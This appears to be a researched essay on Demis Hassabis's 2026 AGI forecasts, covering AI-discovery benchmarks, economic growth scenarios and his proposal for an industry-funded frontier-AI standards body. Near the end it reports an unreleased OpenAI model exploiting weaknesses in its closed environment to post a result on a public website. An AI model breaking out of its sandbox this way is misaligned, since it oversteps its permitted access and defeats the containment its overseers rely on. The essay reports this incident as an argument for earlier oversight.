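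In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed a more demanding version. They rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the specialist vocabulary, and a model had to reconstruct the solution. A later version of the project, subtitled "Can LLMs Solve Research Problems From Parametric Memory Alone?", uses problems from papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2025 and 2026. For *AInstein* (2025), 20 expert AI researchers evaluated solutions that were mostly conceptual and untested by experiment. The project is a useful test of whether a model can propose a sensible approach, but most conference papers are ordinary research, and a proposal that convinces an expert can still fail in practice.

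### Invented worlds

ARIA's invented worlds avoid the problem of recognition, because nobody has published their laws. The agency built a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model take different roles. One explores the world with three to six simulated instruments. Another proposes several hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. The last three repeat their steps until the system submits a theory or runs out of time.

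Neither of the leading models was better at everything. GPT-5.5 found all the chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two, but in a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. The other three worlds included some rules that no model found. But scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, which suggests that any limit these tests reveal may not last long.

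ARIA keeps the details secret so that future models can't learn them in training. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) took the opposite approach in July. It registered its experiments in advance, used two judges and a human check, and published every prompt and response. Other researchers can examine that work much more closely, but developers may end up training on it, so its parallel worlds will become less useful over time.

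A more basic weakness is that an agent in an invented world learns the laws by experiment. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined eight episodes in which physicists formed new concepts for the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. Its methods, which justify a concept by measurements, could account for only two. Four of the others began without any measurement. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for instance, so that certain reactions would cancel in the mathematics, and experiments found it later. Einstein similarly developed general relativity to remove a conflict between two theories. An invented world would test this ability better if it came with two successful theories that contradicted each other.

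Marking the answers is also hard. A common check on a simplified description of a physical system is whether its future states can be predicted from its current one. The paper applied this check to a description that replaces every state with zero. Its future is perfectly predictable because zero always follows zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second check, which required the description to preserve quantities chosen in advance, rejected it every time. An Einstein test should likewise require more than a coherent theory. Correct predictions of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight would be good second checks.

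### How many wrong ideas per discovery?

A mathematical argument suggests that a model capable of discovery must also make many false claims. It starts from a rule for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 10 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10 in 100. Facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data, called monofacts, give a similar estimate of how much the data leave out.

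In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used monofacts (facts that appear exactly once in the training data) to show that a well-calibrated language model must state falsehoods at some minimum rate. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often they occur. They assumed that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that discovery would be almost impossible under these assumptions. The chance that a new statement is true would be at most about e⁻ᵐ, where m measures how rare true statements are, or about two in a billion if m is 20.

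But scientists don't choose hypotheses at random. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of statements that the existing evidence makes plausible but doesn't settle. If the statements a model makes there have an average chance γ of being true, then

discoveries ÷ false claims = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

The model makes one false claim for each discovery when γ is 50%, and 99 when γ is 1%. A model can improve the ratio by sticking to safe ideas, but these lead to smaller discoveries.

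They also derive an upper limit on how often a model makes discoveries. Leaving out a small term for sampling error, it is

chance of a discovery ≤ β × (μ + calibration error)

where μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, and β is the highest chance of being true that any frontier statement has. If μ is 20%, β is 10% and the model is perfectly calibrated, at most 2% of its statements can be discoveries.

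To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with particular properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a particular pattern of gene activity. The correct answers were from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In both subjects and in two families of models, models whose training data contained more monofacts made more discoveries. The effect weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated. This could handicap historical models, whose developers have so little text that they train on it repeatedly.

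These limits don't rule out passing the test, because they apply to what a model proposes from its training data, and a complete system could use new experiments to eliminate wrong ideas. In the experiments that found these limits, every answer also had a known form, either a chemical formula or a change to a DNA sequence. But in 1911 nobody could have told a machine that the answer would be a theory of curved space and time.

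## Ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed

Hassabis expects AGI to change much more than science. In his keynote on 19 February, he compared its arrival to that of fire or electricity. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he predicted "something like 10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution". He expected the change to come ten times as fast, "probably unfolding in a matter of a decade" instead of a century.

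Hassabis had been making the comparison since at least August 2025. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he told *The Guardian* the change would be ten times bigger and "maybe 10 times faster". He repeated the comparison in December on Google DeepMind's podcast, and later on the 20VC podcast, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He also used it in his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. At Stanford in May, as at the round table in New Delhi, he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", which he called "probably an underestimate", according to McDowell's transcript.

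Ten times as much change as the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year. The hundredfold figure describes the pace, and the total change is still ten times as large.

### What counts as impact

StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), a transcript of the December podcast, contains Hassabis's fullest account of the Industrial Revolution. He credited it with lower child mortality, modern medicine, abundant food and modern transport. He also said it took roughly a century and dislocated different groups of workers at different times, and that people had to create new organisations, such as trade unions, to restore the balance.

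So he means something broader than income, but most of the items on his list are hard to multiply by ten. Child deaths, for example, can't fall by more than 100%. Some of the items also came later than the century he has in mind, since doctors in 1860 had few effective treatments.

Economists can multiply income, which they usually measure by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. But GDP would leave out part of what Hassabis cares about. He told the Stanford audience that about three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold's protein structures, which Google gives away. A free database adds almost nothing to GDP directly, although any drugs companies develop with it will count. AGI could therefore improve people's lives more than GDP would show.

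### Britain from 1760 to 1860

The original Industrial Revolution was slow. In their 2015 reconstruction of Britain's national accounts, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per head rose by about three-quarters between 1750 and 1850. It grew by an average of about 0.4% a year before 1800 and 0.7% afterwards, well below what is now considered normal in rich countries.

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam power came only after 1830. The industries that used steam early on were too small a part of the economy to produce those gains sooner.

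Wages rose even more slowly than output. Robert Allen, another economic historian, estimated in 2009 that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for inflation grew by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. Wages then grew faster than output for the rest of the century.

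At ten times the speed, a sixty-year pause would last six years only if every part of the process sped up equally. People can't retrain or set up new institutions ten times as fast just because the technology improves ten times as fast.

### Three readings of the claim

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that income per head doubled in a century. That is a little more than Broadberry and colleagues' estimate. The yearly growth rate needed over a decade is

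growth = (income at the end ÷ income at the start)^(1/10) − 1

The answer depends on what Hassabis means by ten times the impact.

| What happens in ten years | Income afterwards | Growth per year | Growth if the original rise was 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rise as in the Industrial Revolution | 2 times | 7% | 6% |
| Ten times the gain | 11 times | 27% | 24% |
| The same rise ten times over | 1,024 times | 100% | 75% |

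The first reading includes the speed but not the tenfold impact. The second raises the gain from 100% to 1,000%. In the third, each doubling counts as one Industrial Revolution, so income doubles every year instead of every century.

"Ten times the gain" is the most natural reading of Hassabis's words. Under that reading, American output per head would rise from about $90,000 a year to about $1 million. Under the third reading it would reach about $92 million, which he surely doesn't have in mind.

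In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer people will be and then working out the growth rate. For people to be twice as rich in 15 years, for example, growth needs to be only 4.7% a year.

### The case for explosive growth

Economists call growth "explosive" when it is sustained at about ten times the rate rich countries are used to. Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, so explosive growth would be 20% or more.

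The argument starts with a limit on ordinary investment. A delivery firm with one driver gains little from a second lorry. If AI can drive, the second lorry is as useful as the first, and the firm can spend its earnings on a third. Once machines replace workers throughout the economy, output can pay for more machines, which produce more output, without waiting for the population to grow. In the simplest version, in which machines do everything,

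growth = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − wear and tear

A rich country invests about a quarter of its output. Its capital is worth about three years' output and loses roughly 5% of its value a year. These figures give growth of only about 3% a year, so replacing every worker with machines no more productive than today's would not cause explosive growth. For growth of 27%, the average piece of capital would have to produce output worth its own price in a little over nine months, which some AI hardware might do but houses and power stations don't.

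Research could raise machines' productivity to that level. AI that automates research would lead to better machines, which would provide more resources for research. AI companies hope for the same feedback in their own laboratories, but here it would operate across the whole economy.

In a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50–70% of them. The size of the effect surprised the researchers. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy with autonomous AI agents to one in which people use AI only as a tool. Assuming that developers solve the safety problems and the transition is cheap, the economy with agents grows by an average of 3.8 percentage points more per year and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

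History offers some support. In a debate published as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Such catch-up shows that people can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough for double-digit growth. It isn't a precedent for inventing technology at that speed, because those countries could copy what already existed.

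### Weak links

The main counterargument is that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from the tasks it can. Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

Suppose that an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, as a recipe does. AI makes a share s of the work free, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining work. Income is then multiplied by

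1 ÷ (1 − s)

Software makes up 2% of GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make people only 2% richer, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). Making half of all work free would only double income. For income to rise elevenfold, the second reading of Hassabis's claim, AI would have to take over 91% of the work.

People can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, so fixed proportions are too strict. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume moderate flexibility. In this simple example, that squares the result:

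1 ÷ (1 − s)²

Elevenfold income would then require AI to take over about 70% of the work.

This matters for Hassabis because his AGI would do all cognitive work but not necessarily physical work. Korinek and colleagues' figures imply that office, sales, professional and management jobs make up about 60% of the economy's tasks. Making all of that work free would multiply income by 2.5 under the strict formula and by about 6 under the flexible one, neither of which is close to eleven. Reaching eleven would also require capable robots, unless AGI led to far better machines.

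The two formulas give final levels of income, not growth rates, which people often confuse. Under the flexible formula, making 30% of work free doubles income. That could mean growth of 20% a year, as in Epoch AI's simulation, but only for about four years. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of technology to the light bulb, which raised growth only until everyone had one, and contrasts it with inventions that have longer-lasting effects, such as the microscope, which made research more productive.

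Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a fuller model from American data. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), about half of past growth came from automation because automation moved tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Yet Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites Jones and Tonetti's projections that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become noticeable after 2100.

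In their fastest scenario, by contrast, all technology improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then, because the blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Both sides accept that weak links slow growth but disagree about how long the links will last.

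### Other brakes on growth

Ben Moll is an economist, and Alex Imas joined Google DeepMind to study the economics of AGI. In an essay giving their personal views, they accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that it would require five things at once:

- Companies throughout the economy automate quickly.
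- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on human services or scarce physical goods.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second condition is less obvious than the others. When something becomes cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less. Computers are everywhere, but the Stanford slides show that information technology still accounts for less than 5% of American output. If AI made legal advice nearly free, people might spend the savings on restaurants, nursing or houses by the sea, which are limited by the amount of coastline, and AI can't increase that.

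Hassabis thinks AGI would remove many of the physical limits. On the December podcast he suggested that fusion could make energy almost free, which would make it affordable to turn seawater into drinking water or rocket fuel. At Stanford he spoke of using the resources of the whole solar system. But he gave a timescale of 10, 20 or 30 years for that, so even on his timetable some limits could remain after the decade in which he expects most of the change.

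Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, and stress that it is not a forecast. Ten years of growth at that rate would raise output by 48–63%, compared with 22% at the usual 2%. Their supposedly sceptical figure is therefore not far below the first reading in the table, which is an Industrial Revolution in a decade.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues worked out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by the start of 2030. They did not assign probabilities to these scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026.

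| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP above the level without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Average wage above the level without AI | – | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, companies use AI for 30% of all tasks, or about half of today's cognitive work, and AI more than doubles productivity on those tasks. Even if growth then stayed at 15.4% for a decade, income would reach between four and five times its starting level, less than half of what the second reading requires.

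The gap between wages and output in the extreme scenario resembles the one during Engels' pause. In Allen's account of that period, wages gained about a quarter as much as output, and in the scenario the average wage gains about 30% as much. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other workers earn 33.6% more because their labour has become relatively scarce.

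Growth could be faster than the model projects, because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics and leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, a figure Korinek and colleagues describe as probably a lower bound.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario and to Moll and Imas's baseline.

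### Are economists too sceptical?

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "always a little bit astounded" when he talked to economists about AI. He complained that they were "pretty skeptical" and asked where AI was showing up in GDP, when he thought they should be planning for something ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution. He wanted another Keynes to work out what an economy without scarcity would look like.

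The best-known sceptic is Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 1% over a decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that companies could profitably automate by the average saving on each. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that in June 2026 he still put the gain at about 0.55%, with AI taking over about 5% of tasks. By his method, those figures imply an average saving of about 11% per task.

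Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for really large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", so an estimate for limited AI doesn't refute Hassabis's claim about AGI. Acemoglu doubts that AGI is near, because current models fail where human judgement matters most. He and Hassabis therefore disagree mainly about when AGI will come.

In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement warning that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in much less time. Acemoglu was among those who signed, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

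This is close to what Hassabis had asked for, though nothing suggests that the economists were replying to him. They left out his number and wrote "could" where he usually says "probably". One of the organisers, Tom Cunningham of METR, compared the situation to driving in fog. If Hassabis was complaining that economists weren't taking AGI seriously, his complaint was already out of date. He may instead have meant that they don't accept his tenfold figure. Most still don't, and he has never published a calculation that might persuade them.

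### Output and jobs in 2026

So far AI has barely affected the economy as a whole. In May, Bank of America put AI's effect at 0.1%, according to Fortune (2026), but the bank expected the eventual productivity boost to be perhaps ten times as large. In October, Imas described the broader economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" and expected AI to affect wages before employment.

This is weak evidence against Hassabis, because AGI does not exist yet and early statistics on steam would have looked just as unimpressive. But the history of steam also fits his forecast poorly, since its gains took sixty years to arrive and he expects AGI to change the world in ten.

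Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the job market as a whole as also relatively muted so far, although people's use of AI has grown rapidly. They say this could be because the economy is in something like their modest scenario, in which case the effects will stay small, or because it is at the very beginning of a more extreme one. In their model, the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so we can't tell from today's overall employment figures which explanation is right.

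The evidence on young workers is more specific. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a dashboard following 4.6 million workers showed employment falling by more than 4% a year among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI. In August, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement of workers, but the employment gap they associate with AI had widened to 19% for the young. Such estimates depend heavily on which jobs count as exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

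## The risks Hassabis named and the measures he proposed

In India, Hassabis warned that hostile people or states could misuse AI, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and that people could lose control of AI systems as they become more autonomous. Five to eight years would be a short time to prepare, since the European Union needed more than three years just to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

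His keynote on 19 February was less specific about what to do. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he wanted researchers to use the scientific method to find out what AI systems can do, and to build "good guardrails and monitoring systems". Guardrails limit a model's behaviour, for example by making it refuse to help with a weapon, and monitoring means watching what the model does in use. He also said technologists should not decide everything, and that governments, artists, social scientists and philosophers should take part.

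Open Magazine's *Demis Hassabis Calls India AI Impact Summit a "Pivotal Moment"* quotes him as calling the summit an important place for "international dialogue and hopefully cooperation". More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's closing statement, the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and because it was voluntary, no laboratory had to change how it tests or releases models.

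### A slower path and a prisoner's dilemma

Hassabis would have preferred a slower approach. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June, he said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The best scientists would have criticised each other's ideas and tried to understand each step before taking the next. AGI might have taken ten years longer, but the world could have had specialised systems such as AlphaFold in the meantime.

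AlphaFold is good evidence for the last point, since it did not need general intelligence. But a shared laboratory slows development only if nobody outside it moves faster. Hassabis said chatbots ended his hopes for this path. Language models worked better than he had expected, and companies could improve them by spending more money.

He described the resulting competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. The table scores the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with laboratory A's score first.

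| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each gain a point by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and score 2, although they could both have scored 3 by testing. A promise to test doesn't help, because each would still gain a point by breaking it. A two-point penalty for skipping the tests would help, because rushing would then score 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a hasty one, a point less than testing in each case.

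The laboratories may be in a better position than this. Hassabis said none of their leaders wants a catastrophe. If a rushed model could cause a disaster that also hurt its maker, rushing ahead of a careful rival might be worth only 2.5 points instead of 4. Each laboratory would then prefer to test as long as it was confident the other was testing too. A voluntary agreement could work if the laboratories could check on each other.

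Hassabis wanted some government involvement but worried that regulation would be too slow, saying that rules written two years earlier would already be "ancient history". He wanted rules that could adapt quickly, probably using information from the leading laboratories, and promised a plan later in the year.

### The July proposal

Hassabis published the plan on 14 July, after a difficult month for American AI companies. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". He told Axios that AI-driven cyberattacks were "warning shots", and that within 18 months open-source models might have the same cyber abilities, as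 well as far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

In the essay, which put AGI a few years away, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI models, the most capable ones. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

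The process would work as follows:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from. Other models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
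3. The body tests the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields. It also checks whether the model tries to get round its guardrails or deceive people. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become compulsory for any frontier model sold in the United States. Hassabis gave no date for this requirement, but he told Axios he wanted the body operating within months, ideally before the end of the year.

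The body would need enough money to hire leading experts and pay for computing power, and the industry would provide most of it. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The laboratories would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months.

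He also listed good practices for the laboratories, such as vetting key staff, protecting their computers and spending enough on safety research. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. This is the closest the proposal comes to the CERN path. Hassabis did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide on it or what would happen to a laboratory that refused.

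The essay makes 30 days the maximum, although Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as "at least 30 days". Some dangers arise before a developer plans any release. Kahn reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, the one that had solved an Erdős problem in May, spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed environment to try to post a result on a public website, as one of its instructions had told it to. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent that.

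### Do his views fit together?

According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that passing laws before people understand a technology almost inevitably leads to the wrong regulation, which he said is worse than none. That sounds like a retreat from his position in July, when he called for urgent action and a test that could become law.

The two positions are compatible if his objection is to detailed rules that legislators write in advance and seldom revise. Under his July plan, a law could require developers to pass the tests while experts kept changing them. This also fits his complaint at Stanford about regulation that becomes outdated. His preference for a CERN-like project doesn't contradict the plan either, because he presented it as what he would have chosen before the race began.

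Timing is the harder problem, because Hassabis wrote in the July essay that progress at the frontier was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. If governments have to understand it before they act, AGI may arrive first. If AGI came at the early end of his October forecast, a standards body that opened in early 2027 would have less than two years to develop its tests, show that they work and get them into law. The early end of the forecast he gave in New Delhi would have allowed about four. His shorter forecast therefore makes a long voluntary stage harder to justify, and he has not set a deadline for ending it.

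### The objection that AI companies would write their own rules

When he made the proposal, Hassabis ran one of the laboratories the body would test. The body's industry members would help decide which models count as frontier models, what the tests cover and how hard they are to pass. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry determined to race ahead.

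FINRA's record gives critics some support. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms high-risk in the first year it had the power to, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG is not neutral, since it advises firms that bring or defend lawsuits over investments, but Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran FINRA's enforcement.

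Other critics worry more that the first stage is voluntary. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for this but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. The record of earlier voluntary promises supports this concern. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies on the most serious risks, and four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' policies, including Google DeepMind's, had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

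A compulsory American test would also have limited effect abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that the only reason Hassabis gives foreign developers to take part is access to the American market. That is a strong reason for a company that wants American customers, but it doesn't apply to a government building a model for its own army. China has called for a global organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

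### The reply, and the alternatives

Hassabis's best reply to the charge of self-interest is that outsiders can't yet write good tests without the laboratories' help, because the laboratories see new abilities first. His plan would also reduce the laboratories' influence over time by giving the body an independent majority and secret tests of its own. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, but their praise doesn't settle whether those measures would be enough, because it could mean either that the plan was sensible or that they expected it to be lenient.

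A government regulator would have its own weaknesses. Kahn reports that the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House.

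Voluntary promises have also helped, since the public would know less about how companies handle serious risks if none of the twelve had published a policy. But the Future of Life Institute linked the fuller policies of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. That suggests companies do more when a legal duty is coming, which is a reason to set a date for the compulsory stage.

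Hassabis's rivals disagreed with him mainly about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their plans. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from the first day. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, also goes further than Hassabis's plan. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. These examiners could have investigated OpenAI's escaping model during development, which a test before release could not do.

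Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published two weeks before the essay, responded to a similar offer that AI executives made to G7 leaders in June. It advised governments to accept the companies' help in setting standards, but to include civil society and make the results enforceable. This compromise answers most of the objections well, because companies can contribute knowledge that nobody else has without deciding whether to obey the rules.

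### From a federal body to an industry one

At first the American government seemed likely to adopt something close to Hassabis's plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the new body, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. Officials then drafted an executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

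In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

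Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's enforcement powers remained undefined, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The table compares this plan with Hassabis's July proposal.

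| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The companies' plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Yes | No |
| Who tests the models | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided; the body would at least support outside testers |
| Are the tests compulsory? | Voluntary at first, then required for the American market | No legal requirement |
| Models covered | All frontier models, open or closed, from any country | Probably not Meta's or many open-source models at first |

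The companies' plan includes some useful work. The body would set rules for reporting accidents, define qualifications for auditors and turn the laboratories' earlier promises into specific standards. Shared standards would also help each laboratory see whether the others were being careful. That could be enough if they all want to avoid a disaster more than to get ahead.

If the laboratories are in a true prisoner's dilemma, it won't be enough, because each could still gain by rushing. Hassabis's plan dealt with this by eventually closing the American market to untested frontier models, which only a government can do. Companies left out at the start would also be free to rush. 李 also reports the opposite worry, that the founding companies could use the standards to keep out competitors, especially open-source developers.
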